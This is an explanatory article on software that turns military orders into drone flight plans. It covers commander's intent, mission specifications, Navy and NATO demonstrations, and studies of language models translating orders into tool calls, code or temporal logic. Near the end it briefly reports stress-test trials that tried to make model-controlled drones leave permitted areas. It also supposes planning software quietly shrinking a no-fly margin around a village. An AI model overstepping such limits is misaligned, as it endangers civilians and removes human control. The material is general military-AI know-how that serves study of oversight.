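# Automatic drone flight planning from military orders, and human oversight of it

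## How a drone mission is ordered and planned

Automatic drone flight planning uses software to turn a military order into instructions a drone can follow. A commander specifies an area, what to look for there and how soon the answer is needed. The software then works out where one or more drones should fly, at what height, and where their cameras should point. Drones have followed pre-programmed routes for decades, but using software to get from the order to the route is newer. In the US Army, soldiers still largely do that work themselves.

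The example used throughout is an invented order. The commander of an infantry battalion suspects that truck-mounted rocket launchers are hidden in a valley 6 km long and 4 km wide. The commander orders the staff to watch the valley, report within 40 minutes, use two drones and keep clear of the one village.

### The valley, planned by hand

The order is a request for information about the enemy, and it has to be turned into a plan that a crew can fly. An officer on the battalion staff, usually from operations or intelligence, marks the corners of the valley on a map. This defines the area of interest, the ground about which the commander wants information. The officer adds the type of vehicle and the deadline, and draws a restricted zone around the village. A drone must avoid this volume of airspace, either always or at stated times.

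The unit must then request airspace. An Army commander "owns" the ground but not the airspace above it, as Braszko and Marvel explain in a 2025 handbook for the Center for Army Lessons Learned. The joint force's air commander normally controls that airspace and lends out blocks of it on request. Companies send their requests to the battalion operations officer, who combines them and passes them to an airspace cell at brigade. The cell checks them for conflicts with artillery fire, helicopters and other drones. A drone that stays close to its own platoon rarely needs to go through this process. The handbook's example of a standing rule is to remain below 200 feet and within 500 metres of the platoon. The valley is far too big for that rule, and a medium-range drone working at up to 500 feet needs its own airspace request. Brigade staff normally don't track the drone live. For routine flights,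 the cell relies on agreed paths and height limits, which work only if every crew keeps to them.

Next, a soldier draws the route on the ground control station, the equipment people use to send plans to drones and receive their reports. In a small unit, the same soldier often flies the route. The U.S. Army's *Army Unmanned Aircraft System Operations* (2006), a manual that expired in 2008, counts the station, the operators and the transport vehicles as parts of the "system", along with the aircraft.

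Drawing the route is mostly arithmetic. If each camera covers a strip 500 metres wide, searching the valley lengthwise takes eight passes of 6 km, which is 48 km in all and 24 km for each drone. At 15 metres a second, that takes just under 27 minutes. The Army asks for 30 minutes of endurance from its medium-range drone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems Programs* (2026). That leaves about three minutes for turns, the flight out and back, and the detour around the village. Flying higher would widen the strip but make a truck under trees harder to recognise. The soldier could leave out slopes where no truck could stand, or ask for the battalion's long-range drone, for which the Army wants an endurance of five to ten hours.

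During the flight, the vehicle operator supervises the aircraft's position, battery and radio link, while the sensor operator points the camera. The 2010 revision of the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft System Flight Regulations* (2006) treats these as separate duties (aircraft operator and payload operator) and also lists a mission coordinator, a crew chief and a ground observer. With a quadcopter that weighs less than five pounds, one soldier may well both fly the aircraft and point the camera. An analyst watches the pictures, judges, for example, whether a long shape beside a barn is a rocket launcher or a timber lorry, and reports to the commander. If the analyst cannot tell, they ask for another look, and somebody redraws the route.

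These handovers are slow, but they also serve as an informal check, since a sensor operator who sees rooftops where the map shows empty fields can speak up. Software that takes over a person's role also removes the check that person provided, unless someone deliberately restores it.

### The flight plan and the autopilot

The soldier at the ground control station produces a flight plan, which is a timed list of the drone's positions, heights and sensor actions. One line of the valley plan might put the first drone at a given grid position at minute nine, 120 metres above the ground, moving at 15 metres a second, with the camera tilted down and to the left. A usable plan also states where the drone should go if the radio link drops, at what battery level it should turn home, and which boundaries it must never cross. The plan must also state what heights are measured from, because a point 120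 metres above the launch point may be inside a hillside at the far end of the valley.

The autopilot, a controller on the drone, flies this plan. It estimates the drone's position, typically from satellite navigation, motion sensors and air pressure, and compares the estimate with the planned path. It then adjusts the motors or control surfaces to reduce any difference, and repeats this process many times a second. Once the drone comes within a set distance of a listed position, the autopilot moves to the next entry and triggers any camera action that belongs to it. If the link drops, the autopilot follows the instructions for a lost link.

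This process uses no information about rocket launchers or the reason for avoiding the village. If the staff officer typed the village's coordinates wrongly, a good autopilot will accurately follow a route over it.

### Flight, planning and targets

Public debate about "autonomous drones" tends to confuse three jobs that software might do. The first is automated flight, which the autopilot handles. This is an old capability, and an earlier U.S. Marine Corps manual already defined a drone as an aircraft that can "fly autonomously or be piloted remotely". The second is automated planning, in which software called a planner computes the flight plan from the order. The third is automated target selection, in which software chooses what to attack.

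How dangerous a kind of automation is depends on the damage an error can do. A flight error in the valley means losing a drone. A planning error leaves a stretch of ground unseen, or sends a camera over people whom the commander wanted left alone. An error in choosing targets can kill the driver of the timber lorry. The dangerous kind is not necessarily newer. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) points out that the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on.

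The people buying these systems do not always distinguish between flight, planning and target selection. In October 2025 Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’* described what soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division needed next for a drone they had built themselves: software to fly it and help it decide where to drop grenades. That request covers both flight and target selection, and presumably the planning between them.

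The distinction between planning and targeting is worth keeping, but the two overlap. The US military's process for assigning aircraft to missions includes a stage for developing targets and another for allocating aircraft, so planning and targeting already share a workflow. Reconnaissance planning also influences targeting without being part of it. If a planner sends both drones to the northern end of the valley first, people will find the launchers there, and perhaps strike them, while those in the south have time to drive away.

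A human is in the loop at a given step when the system must wait for a person's approval before continuing. A human is on the loop when the system continues by itself while a person watches and can change or stop it. Both terms describe a step in the process, so applying either one to a whole drone tells us little. In the valley, the vehicle operator can be on the loop for steering while the commander is in the loop for the route. There are also finer grades of approval between the two.

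### Why armies want the planning automated

Soldiers themselves give crew size as the reason for automation. At a panel in October 2025, Brig. Gen. Travis McIntosh, a deputy commander of the 101st, said that a drone ambush takes four soldiers: one to fly, one to guard, one to carry the equipment and one to set up antennas. Defense One reported that he called this "the wrong math" and said AI would be useful once soldiers could fly drones "by command, not by pilot". The drones would then have to interpret commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits.

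On a literal reading of McIntosh's numbers, software that flies and plans would replace only one of the four soldiers, because somebody still has to carry the drone, put up the antennas and keep watch. Having one person direct several drones at once would free more soldiers, and that depends much more on automating the planning than the flying. An autopilot can already hold a course unaided, but a single soldier cannot draw and redraw eight routes while the enemy moves.

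The growing number of drones makes this more pressing. Braszko and Marvel predict in their handbook that each manoeuvre brigade will soon employ hundreds of them, all using the same airspace arrangements. According to *Drone Dominance* (Collins, 2026), the Pentagon plans to spend $1 billion over two years on more than 200,000 drones and has told the Army to give every squad small expendable ones by the end of fiscal 2026. The 200,000 are one-way attack drones, so their number is a poor guide to how many reconnaissance flights there will be, but they will add to traffic in the same airspace. Operators are in shorter supply than drones. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND which found that the Army lacked the means to train enough of them.

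The argument that automatic planning saves time is strong in principle, but the figures people quote for it come from other kinds of work. Planning a day of air sorties takes 72 hours in the US joint system, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI tools could greatly shorten this. They point to the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where in 2022 a team of 20 using the Maven Smart System, a data and decision-support platform, did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. But that comparison is about targeting, and the planning tools they propose do not exist yet. Small Army drones also don't usually wait for the 72-hour cycle, although they must follow the airspace orders that come with it. The timing in the valley example is more persuasive, because if the flying takes 27 of the 40 minutes, 13 remain for the request, the airspace check, the route, the launch and the analyst's work.

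Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also found that the hard part of both processes they studied was getting at the data, a problem that faster software will not solve. Much of the data sits in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats. If the brigade's airspace plan is a slide, a planner cannot check a route against it until somebody turns the slide into data.

### What became of the Army's draft strategy

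McIntosh was speaking alongside Maj. Gen. Clair Gill, the Army's senior aviator, who said that the service had finished a draft of its drone strategy. The draft's themes were "universal interoperability and autonomy", and it called for a new career field, advanced training and drones that soldiers build themselves. Gill said that soldiers could already tell a drone what to do using large language models, AI systems trained on text that can turn an instruction into structured output or code, while McIntosh described this as something the Army had yet to achieve. McIntosh's account looks closer to what units had, since Defense One described the Army as still looking for software that would let drones take orders.

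A year later the Army does not appear to have published a final version, but parts of the programme have gone ahead. The Army merged its drone operators and drone repairers into one job, 15X, and began training for it in January 2026 (Herlick, 2026, *Maj. Gen. Gill outlines Army Aviation transformation at AUSA Luncheon*). Gill's list of what a 15X soldier can do includes "plan" (Herlick, 2026, *New training, new tech, new aircraft will define Army Aviation’s future*), so the Army is still training people for the work that an automatic planner would take over. Doctrine has moved more slowly, and the manual on tactical use of small drones was still in preparation in spring 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’*.

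Then the leadership changed. In August 2026 the Army said that it would end an experimental drone battalion in Europe less than a year after setting it up (Sampson, 2026, *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe*). Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll, the drone programme's most prominent remaining backer, resigned the same month. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz does not go so far as to call these events a retreat. He suggests that the new acting chief of staff may only be setting his own priorities, and that much of the money comes from outside the Army. The administration has asked for around $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which belongs to the Secretary of Defense's office.

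A memo of 1 October 2026 supported his view, at least on paper. It ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and put one office in charge of buying the priority systems, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). *LaNeve to industry* (Sampson, 2026) reported that the Army formed the command by redesignating its existing Futures and Concepts Command.

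It is less clear what happened to the software. Herlick's accounts of two speeches Gill gave in April 2026 cover jobs, courses, aircraft and new airspace tools due for trials that year, but contain nothing about drones that take orders in words. The Pentagon has made the most visible push for such drones, through a contest called Orchestrator.

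## Turning the commander's order into data

Before a drone can take an order in words, software must turn the order into a mission specification, which is data that software can check and plan from. Most of the valley order fits into one without much trouble. The commander's reason for giving the order, which armies normally record in the commander's intent, fits less easily.

### The parts of commander's intent

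Intent is part of mission command, an approach that most Western armies say they follow. The commander states the aim and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve the aim. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, trace the idea to the Prussian Army of about 150 years ago and quote its current Australian form, in which intent covers the purpose, method and end state and may also include constraints, limitations, assumptions and resources. The Australian Defence Force considers mission command impossible without intent, and wants orders to follow the principle of "what not how".

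US soldiers also use the term "key tasks" for the "significant activities the force must perform" to reach the end state. Lt. Col. Matthew Corbett, an Army intelligence officer, quotes that definition in *Commander's Intent for Machines*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

Suppose this is the battalion commander's full intent for the valley. The purpose is to protect a river crossing that the brigade will use that evening from rockets that could be fired from the valley. The key task is to find any launchers there. The end state is that the commander knows whether the valley holds launchers, and where. The constraints are the 40 minutes, the two drones and the village.

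The key task is easy to turn into data because it specifies a kind of object and a piece of ground. Constraints are also easy when they amount to a number or a line on a map. The end state is harder, because "The commander knows whether the valley holds launchers" has to become a test that software can apply. The test might be that a camera has viewed 95 per cent of the ground where a truck could stand, closely enough for an analyst to recognise one, and somebody has to choose that percentage. The purpose is the hardest to convert because it concerns a place outside the valley and an event that hasn't happened yet, and on the day of the order it doesn't change any position in the flight plan.

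Corbett wants drones to carry part of the commander's intent because jamming can cut them off from their operators. Current autonomous drones follow a rigid plan and cannot change their own tasks when the mission changes. In his fictional case, a ground unit has a list of enemy systems ranked by importance and the areas where it expects to find them. Jamming isolates the unit's drones soon after launch, so they fall back on key tasks the unit loaded beforehand. Each drone visits the areas in sequence and compares its camera images with the list. When it finds a match, it estimates the target's grid coordinates, flies back towards its operator until the radio link returns, and sends them so that artillery can fire. The operator then sends the drone out again with the same intent or a new one.

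Corbett would load the drones in his scenario with the key tasks and end state from the commander's intent, along with facts such as the positions of friendly units, but not the purpose. He calls key tasks the most important component of intent. His example suits his argument unusually well, because "search these places for these things" is nearly data already. He concedes that other key tasks are harder to translate. An order to delay an enemy column, for example, leaves far more to judgement. He is fairly cautious about the technology, noting that the pieces exist but no single military drone combines them, and that little of the research on extracting tasks from written intent has dealt with military orders.

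### The valley order, field by field

One way to write the valley order as a mission specification would be this:

| Field | Entry for the valley | What the planner does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Area of interest | A polygon with four corner coordinates, 6 km by 4 km | Lays search passes inside the boundary and measures how much ground they cover |
| Target type | Truck-mounted rocket launcher | Works out how much detail the camera needs, and so the height and spacing of the passes |
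| Deadline | Answer due 40 minutes after the order | Rejects any plan that finishes too late |
| Priority | Above routine patrols | Settles which mission gets a drone when two missions need the same one |
| Restricted zone | The village outline plus 300 metres, at all heights, for the whole mission | Routes the drones around it and marks any ground that they then cannot see |
| Available drones | Two, each with 30 minutes of endurance, a speed of 15 metres a second and a 500-metre camera strip | Calculates whether the search is possible and divides the passes |
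| Who may change what | The planner may reorder passes; the vehicle operator may move the route within the area; the staff officer may redraw the area; only the commander may change the deadline or the village zone | Makes the changes open to it and refers the rest to a person |

To fill in these fields, the staff officer must decide what the spoken order left open. "Watch the valley" could mean looking at every part of it once, or observing it continuously until further notice. Two drones can barely cover the valley once and cannot keep all of it in view for 40 minutes, so a planner given the second reading should reject the order as impossible.

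The deadline is also easy to enter wrongly. The commander wants an answer within 40 minutes, and the analyst needs time after the last photograph to produce it. If the officer enters 40 minutes as the time by which the flying must end, the planner can produce a plan that meets that limit but makes the report late. It would be more useful to require the last images by minute 32, which leaves the analyst eight minutes. The passes alone take almost 27 minutes, so at most five minutes remain to plan the route, clear the airspace and launch.

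The target type the officer enters guides the planner and also determines what any recognition software on the drone will search for. Software looking for launchers may well pass over a lorry carrying spare rockets, which an analyst who knew what the commander was worried about would probably also report. Mistaking something else for a launcher can be lethal even when the drone is unarmed. Corbett notes that the coordinates relayed by the unarmed drone in his story are likely to lead another unit to fire.

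An officer who enters "Keep clear of the village" as a number is choosing one interpretation of the order, because the right entry depends on the commander's reason. If the commander is worried about a drone falling on somebody, closing the airspace above the rooftops and a small margin around it will do. If the worry is that villagers might hear the drones and warn the enemy, 300 metres may be too little. If the commander wanted the villagers left unobserved, neither zone is enough, because a camera outside it can still look in sideways.

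Planning software can work out the number of drones, so the order need not specify it. The U.S. Navy's Optimized Cross Domain Swarm Sensing software runs thousands of simulations to find the best combination of drones, sensors and arrangement for a mission at sea. The battalion could use a similar tool to find out before launch that three drones would finish the valley comfortably and that two would have hardly any margin.

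Only the last field concerns people's authority over the mission. It is easy to leave out because the planner can compute a route without it. But if wind slows the drones and the search no longer fits into the time allowed, software with no limits on what it may change could cut the margin round the village to 50 metres, and the new plan would pass every check.

The main advantage of a specification over a spoken order is that software can check it before launch. The software can confirm that the polygon closes, that the village zone is where the officer intended relative to the search area, and that two drones have the endurance to fly 48 km of passes. It can also compare the zone with a map of settlements and warn the officer if the map shows an empty field there.

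### Battle Management Language

Machine-readable orders predate the current interest in AI. Battle Management Language (BML) is a formal language that a headquarters' command software can use to exchange orders and reports with simulations or robots. *Using BML to Command and Control UAV Systems in a Coalition* (St-Onge, 2010), presented at a NATO workshop, describes how the government agency Defence Research and Development Canada and the simulation company CAE used BML to give orders to a simulated drone.

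A reconnaissance order in this system could contain one or more areas of interest, a route in or out, different priorities, and control features such as air corridors and restricted areas. These would cover most of the valley order. St-Onge's list doesn't include the purpose of the mission, but it also omits timings, which any real order needs, so it probably doesn't show everything the language can express.

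The order began in BattleView, an army command system, and travelled as BML to the drone simulation. A mission commander would normally interpret the order at that point and divide it into tasks for the people flying the aircraft and pointing the camera, but in the prototype a software agent did this. A simulated ground control station then controlled a simulated MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, using NATO's standard protocol for communicating with drones. The simulation sent back four kinds of report: the drone's general status, the status of its task, contacts and their positions, and damage after a strike. In the valley, a contact report would give the location of a launcher, and a task report would show whether the search was still under way.

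The team used the prototype in 2009 at the final experiment of a NATO research group, MSG-048. Active and retired commanding officers from seven nations spent a week planning and rehearsing coalition operations in a scenario set around the Caspian Sea. St-Onge put the prototype's technical readiness at about 3 on the usual 9-level scale, which means proof of concept. No human drone operators took part, and simplified algorithms simulated target recognition. The team had sketched three kinds of mission but had not yet implemented one of them, close air support, which requires the drone to cooperate closely with troops on the ground.

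The experiment is good evidence that a headquarters can send an order to a drone as data and receive reports the same way, but it is weak evidence about how much work this would save. St-Onge concluded that BML could reduce workload "considerably" and that software agents "may prove to be more reliable than humans", but his slides contain no measurements of either. The team's next step was to let an operator override the automatic mode, deal with an urgent target and then return control to the software.

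### The Navy's CAMP demonstration

On 10 September 2026, seventeen years after the NATO experiment, the US Navy ran a comparable test with a real aircraft. It tested Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning (CAMP) during an exercise off California, using an MQ-20 Avenger, a large jet-powered General Atomics drone, as a stand-in for autonomous combat aircraft that the Navy doesn't yet have.

The Navy's planners already plan missions in software called the Collaborative Mission Planning Continuum, where they enter each aircraft's role, timing, authorities and limitations. According to AVweb, CAMP translates those entries into a format an autonomous aircraft can use to perform its part. The Navy wants the same translation to work for different aircraft and different makers' software, so that planners don't have to rewrite a plan for each. *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature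 aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026) describes a test in which Navy staff shared a plan with an aircraft, covering what it should do and when, and watched the aircraft carry it out.

Capt. Todd Keith, the Navy's programme manager, told reporters that the test showed how to connect "the way operators plan missions today" with the way autonomous aircraft will execute them. General Atomics, the manufacturer, claimed more in a press release, which Seapower Magazine published as *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026). According to the release, the Navy's planner passed mission objectives, constraints and threat information to the company's autonomy software, which then adapted the plan in real time as the scenario changed. Michael Roberts, a General Atomics director, took this as proof that "autonomy can understand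 commander's intent".

Keith's claim is the better supported of the two. Sending an aircraft objectives and information about threats is an advance on sending it a list of positions, because software can then look for another way to do the same job. But software that adapts a plan to a new threat doesn't necessarily understand intent. For that, it would have to recognise when the job no longer serves its purpose. The evidence also calls for some caution, because General Atomics sells the software and some of the participants in the exercise were simulated.

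In the Navy's more restrained account of an earlier test by the same office, drones carried out tasks, but autonomous mission planning was still to come. In December 2025 a simulated F/A-18 fighter directed two autonomous target drones to defend a set of patrol locations. When simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter them, the drones responded "according to their mission tasking" (Southern Maryland News Net, *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*). Veronica Wesson, who leads the office's special projects, said the flight was "laying the foundation for allowing autonomous mission planning in the future", according to NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation procurement command.

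CAMP's original scope also shows how much the authority field may eventually have to contain. GA-ASI (2026), the General Atomics subsidiary that makes the Avenger, announced its selection for the project in April. The plan then was to extend the Navy's planning software to cover behavioural tasking, rules of engagement (the limits on when a force may shoot), AI decision thresholds and debriefing, according to Naval Today's *US Navy taps GA-ASI for next-gen CAMP project* (2026). A decision threshold is presumably the confidence level the software must reach before it acts without human approval. AVweb's report on the September flight mentions a review of the results, but neither it nor Ceder mentions rules of engagement or thresholds, the settings on which human control would most depend if such an aircraft carried weapons.

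Hepworth and colleagues list four functions of mission command: establishing intent, assigning roles and responsibilities, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. The roles, timing, authorities and limitations that CAMP passes on belong almost entirely to the second and third. Hepworth and colleagues also considered whether machines could meet the principles of mission command, and for several they answered "Yes and No", depending on context.

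### When the crossing moves

The difference between a task and its purpose can go unnoticed for a whole mission if nothing changes, because completing the task then serves the purpose. Suppose the brigade moves its river crossing 25 km downstream ten minutes after launch. The launchers have a range of 20 km, and the new site is well outside it.

Every field of the mission specification is still valid, but the drones are searching the wrong valley. They finish their passes, avoid the village and deliver their images on time. The task report shows a completed search, while nobody is looking at the ground from which rockets could hit the new crossing.

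A human crew might have caught this. A sensor operator who knew about the crossing and heard that it had moved would probably ask whether the search still made sense. A crew ordered only to search the valley would carry on as the drones did, which is why the doctrine requires commanders to tell subordinates the purpose of an order. Automation makes the failure more likely because the planner uses only the fields, and the officer who knew the reason may have turned to other work after filling them in.

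The simplest remedy is to add a field that states the purpose in plain words, such as "protects the crossing at this grid reference". The planner would ignore it, but anyone reviewing the mission would see it. A more ambitious remedy is to turn the purpose into a condition that software can check. The specification could store the crossing's position and the launchers' range, with a rule that the search matters only while the valley is less than 20 km from the crossing. When the brigade enters a new position 20 km or more from the valley, the condition fails and the staff officer gets a warning. After a move of only 2 km, the condition might well still hold, and the search would rightly continue.

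The rule covers only the reason that somebody wrote down, and the commander may have others. For example, the commander may want the drones to stay over the old valley so that the enemy keeps expecting a crossing there. If the software cancelled the search because its condition had failed, it would reveal the deception. The drones also should not leave for the next valley on their own, because they would fly through airspace that the brigade may have lent to somebody else. Corbett defends specific, closed tasks as a way to keep people involved in decisions about force. His argument applies here too, because a drone that cannot expand its own task is easier to predict. The drones stay predictable if the software warns the staff officer and leaves the choice to them.

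The warning cannot reach a drone that jamming has cut off, which is the situation for which Corbett proposed loading intent into drones. His drone returns to radio range when it has found something, but he describes no such return for one that has found nothing, and a drone in the wrong valley may well find nothing. In this valley, the flight pattern partly solves the problem. Each drone flies four passes of 6 km, so one that starts at the near end is back there after two passes, a little over 13 minutes into its search, and could listen for new orders without a detour. If the jamming reaches the near end, the drone will go on to search the rest of the valley.

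## Translating plain language into a mission

In the valley example, a staff officer filled in the mission specification by hand. A language model can do much of that work. The commander types or speaks the order, and the model turns it into a form that a planner can use. Developers have tried three main forms: entries in fixed fields or calls to fixed tools; program code; and formulas in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. The form determines how much of the mission a program can check before a drone takes off.

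One clause of the valley order is enough to show the differences: "never enter the village zone and report within 40 minutes".

### Fields and tools

A tool, in this setting, is a function that programmers wrote in advance, with a name and a fixed list of inputs. The language model picks the tools and supplies the inputs. For the valley clause, two calls would do:

```
add_restricted_zone(place="village", margin_m=300, start="launch", end="landing")
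set_report_deadline(minutes_after_order=40)
```

The main advantage of tool calling is that the model can order only actions for which a tool exists. Filling in fields works in much the same way, except that the model completes a form and other software acts on it.

*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for civilian drones that gives the model an even smaller role. The model reads a pilot's instructions and extracts the types of place to visit and the limits to respect. A map service then supplies the locations, and conventional algorithms compute the route. The model therefore never has to produce coordinates from memory, which is important because an invented coordinate could do great harm. The pilot can correct the plan in conversation and change the output of every later stage. Yuan and colleagues keep the model's role this narrow because they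 consider current models too limited for safety-critical flying.

At the other extreme, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, give the model 98 tools that cover nearly everything a common open-source drone can do. They offset this freedom by treating the model as an "untrusted commander". A server between the model and the drone checks every command, asks for confirmation of dangerous ones and enforces its own flight boundary.

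### Program code

A model can also write a program for the mission. Here is one for a single drone in the valley:

```
for leg in search_passes(valley, width_m=500):
    fly(go_around(leg, village_zone))
    if minutes_since_order() > 32:
        break
send_images()
```

The program lays out the passes, bends each one around the village and is meant to stop after minute 32 to leave the analyst eight minutes. It contains two mistakes that are easy to miss. First, it checks the time only at the end of a pass, and a pass takes six minutes and 40 seconds, so a drone that starts one at minute 31 will send its images almost six minutes late. Second, the detour applies only to the search passes, so nothing keeps the drone away from the village on the flight home.

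Having the model write code is popular because code can express loops and conditions that no tool designer foresaw. Ramos Silva and Burke list several research systems in which the model writes in Python or a small language made for drone missions. Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) object in *PEACE* that every such program is new, so developers have to establish safety again for each mission.

### Temporal logic

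Temporal logic states conditions and leaves it to the planner to find a route that meets them. Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, use a version in which each condition concerns a measurable quantity, such as the drone's distance from a boundary, over a stated interval. The operator G ("always") requires a condition to hold at every moment of the interval. The operator F ("eventually") requires it to hold at one moment at least. With times in minutes after the order, the valley clause becomes:

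```
G[0,T] ¬V  ∧  F[0,40] R
```

V means that a drone is inside the village zone, R means that the commander has the report, and T is the time when the last drone lands. The signs ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". In words, no drone is ever inside the zone before the last one lands, and the commander has the report at some moment in the first 40 minutes.

Whoever writes the formula must settle points that the English leaves open, such as how long "never" lasts. If the first part ran only to minute 40, a drone still flying after that could cross the rooftops on its way home without breaking the rule. The formula that Ping and colleagues used for a real flight has this gap, because its no-fly rules expire at 60 seconds, which is also the deadline for the search.

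The software in this system must be able to calculate every condition from the drone's position and speed, so the staff would have to replace R with something like "the drones have flown all eight passes", with minute 32 as the deadline.

The formula also yields a margin, which measures how comfortably a flight satisfies it. For an "always" condition, the margin is the worst value in the interval, so if the drones' closest approach to the village zone is 35 metres, the margin is 35 metres. For an "eventually" condition, it is the best value, and for two conditions joined by "and", it is the smaller of their two margins. The planner favours routes with a large margin. But finishing early does not increase the margin, so a search that ends at minute 31 can score as well as one that ends at minute 20.

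### What software can check before take-off

| Form | What software can check before flight | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fields and tool calls | Every entry has the right type and a permitted value, and comes from somebody allowed to set it | A correct-looking entry for the wrong place, or a call that the model left out |
| Program code | The program runs, and behaves properly in the cases that somebody simulates | Its behaviour in all other cases |
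| Temporal logic | The planned route meets every condition in the formula | A condition missing from the formula, or a flight that departs from the plan |

Checks on tool calls are quick and easy to understand, but approving calls one at a time does not show that together they will complete the mission. Code is the hardest to check, because no method can determine for every possible program whether it will ever send a drone into the village zone. Simulation helps, and would probably expose the late images in the program above if someone thought to simulate a pass starting at minute 31.

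Temporal logic allows the strongest check. Ping and colleagues' planner converts the formula into a set of inequalities, and any route that solves them satisfies the formula at every time step. Each step in their simulations lasted one second. A valley drone covers 15 metres in that time, so it could cut across a corner of the zone between two steps unless the planner kept a margin. The larger limitation is that the proof covers only the formula, so a route can pass the check even if the formula misstates the order.

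These forms can be combined. A model could fill in the fields, and ordinary software could then generate the formula from them. This seems best for an order as regular as the valley one, because the staff officer would review a readable form and the planner would still get conditions it can prove.

### How well the translations work

The results depend heavily on how much of the job developers give the language model. Translation by itself can be very accurate. Ping and colleagues trained a tiny model, with half a billion parameters, on 20,000 pairs of sentences and formulas. On 4,000 further pairs, it produced exactly the right formula 98.0 per cent of the time. It scored 45.2 per cent without the training, and 93.3 per cent when the training examples left out the worked reasoning between sentence and formula. An older model 26 times its size reached 94.8 per cent after training.

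The scoring was strict, since one wrong time limit made the whole formula count as a failure. But even at 98 per cent accuracy, two orders in every hundred would be translated incorrectly. The test sentences also came from the same collection as the training sentences, and a commander under pressure will phrase orders differently.

The team also tried the whole system on a real quadcopter in a civilian search-and-rescue exercise. The instruction was to search three areas within 60 seconds while avoiding five no-fly zones. Computers on the ground translated the instruction and planned the route. The drone finished in time, stayed out of the zones and detected a person waiting for rescue. One mission with one drone shows that the method can work outdoors, but not how often it would.

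MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, left more of the planning to language models in its ASCEND project. The team built three agents, which are language models set up to carry out multi-step tasks. A researcher agent looked up information in a knowledge base, a mission planner agent produced the flight plan, and a manager agent directed the other two and signalled when they had finished. The team asked for a continuous route from Biggs Airfield in Texas to the Rio Grande, along the river for seven miles and back again. The route had to keep a set distance from non-military airports and stay inside the United States, whose border with Mexico follows the river there. According to the laboratory, the agents found the most direct route that avoided no-fly zones and stayed within the height limits.

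The published result is a route on a map, and the laboratory gives no success rate. In October 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration took the work into a programme for generating new aircraft routes. Military units, including the 101st Airborne, have also shown interest.

Daniel Stabile, who worked on ASCEND, first tried a small, cheap model and could not get it to plan missions at all. A slower, more expensive one succeeded. Ping's tiny model was enough for a different task, because it only had to turn a sentence into a formula, and conventional software then found the route. An army that wants the software to run on a tablet without a connection to a data centre therefore has good reason to use the model only for translation.

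Uysal and colleagues tested an arrangement in between. Their system calls the model once to write the whole mission as a list of tool calls. A separate program carries out the list in order and calls the model again only when a step fails. The team tried 108 instructions in a simulator, ranging from simple take-offs to missions of several steps. Eight of the instructions were meant to break safety limits. Plans were most reliable when the instruction contained numbers that could be used directly as a tool's inputs, as in "Fly to position x=3, y=4, z=3".

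Uysal and colleagues also found three recurring kinds of failure. Sometimes the model's plan broke the required format or a mission rule, and the software rejected it or asked for another. Sometimes the drone's camera software could not find the object in the instruction, or could not tell how far away it was, and the search failed. Sometimes the safety layer correctly blocked a step, which ended the mission. In longer missions, an undetected early failure could ruin the later steps. The researchers call these results preliminary and report no success rates, so it is unclear how often each failure occurs.

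Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, gave the model the largest job. It ran the mission from take-off to landing with no person involved, using tools to read the state of each drone and send it somewhere, and taking each result into account before the next step. Six models attempted four civilian missions ten times each, with ten simulated drones. They had to cover a rectangle of 400 by 300 metres with the help of a planning tool, cover it without that tool, form a star, and read ground sensors to decide whether to irrigate. These are the success rates of the four stronger models:

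| Model | Coverage with planning tool | Coverage without it | Star formation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT 5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The remaining two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B, never completed the irrigation mission. Iannoli and colleagues infer from GPT 5.2's first two results that it used the planning tool badly. They may be right, but the two missions also had different pass criteria. With the tool, every drone had to reach its assigned place, land and switch off its motors. Without it, a run passed if at least one drone took off and landed inside the rectangle and no drones collided. GPT 5.2 often got the drones into position but failed to finish the landing.

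The irrigation results are more worrying for anyone who wants to give a drone conditional orders. The rule was to irrigate if the average humidity was 57 per cent or lower, or the temperature was 30°C or higher. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in nine runs out of ten, but decided correctly in only four. GPT 5.2 tended to irrigate when it should not have, and DeepSeek V3.2 did the opposite. Newer models may well do better, but even so, ordinary software should handle comparisons between two numbers.

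Ramos Silva and Burke got better results with their closely supervised tools. In over 1,000 simulated flights, eight of eleven models completed at least 90 per cent of six flying missions, and no drone left the permitted area in 110 trials designed to make it do so. On real quadcopters, models from five companies succeeded in all ten attempts at a mission they had not seen before.

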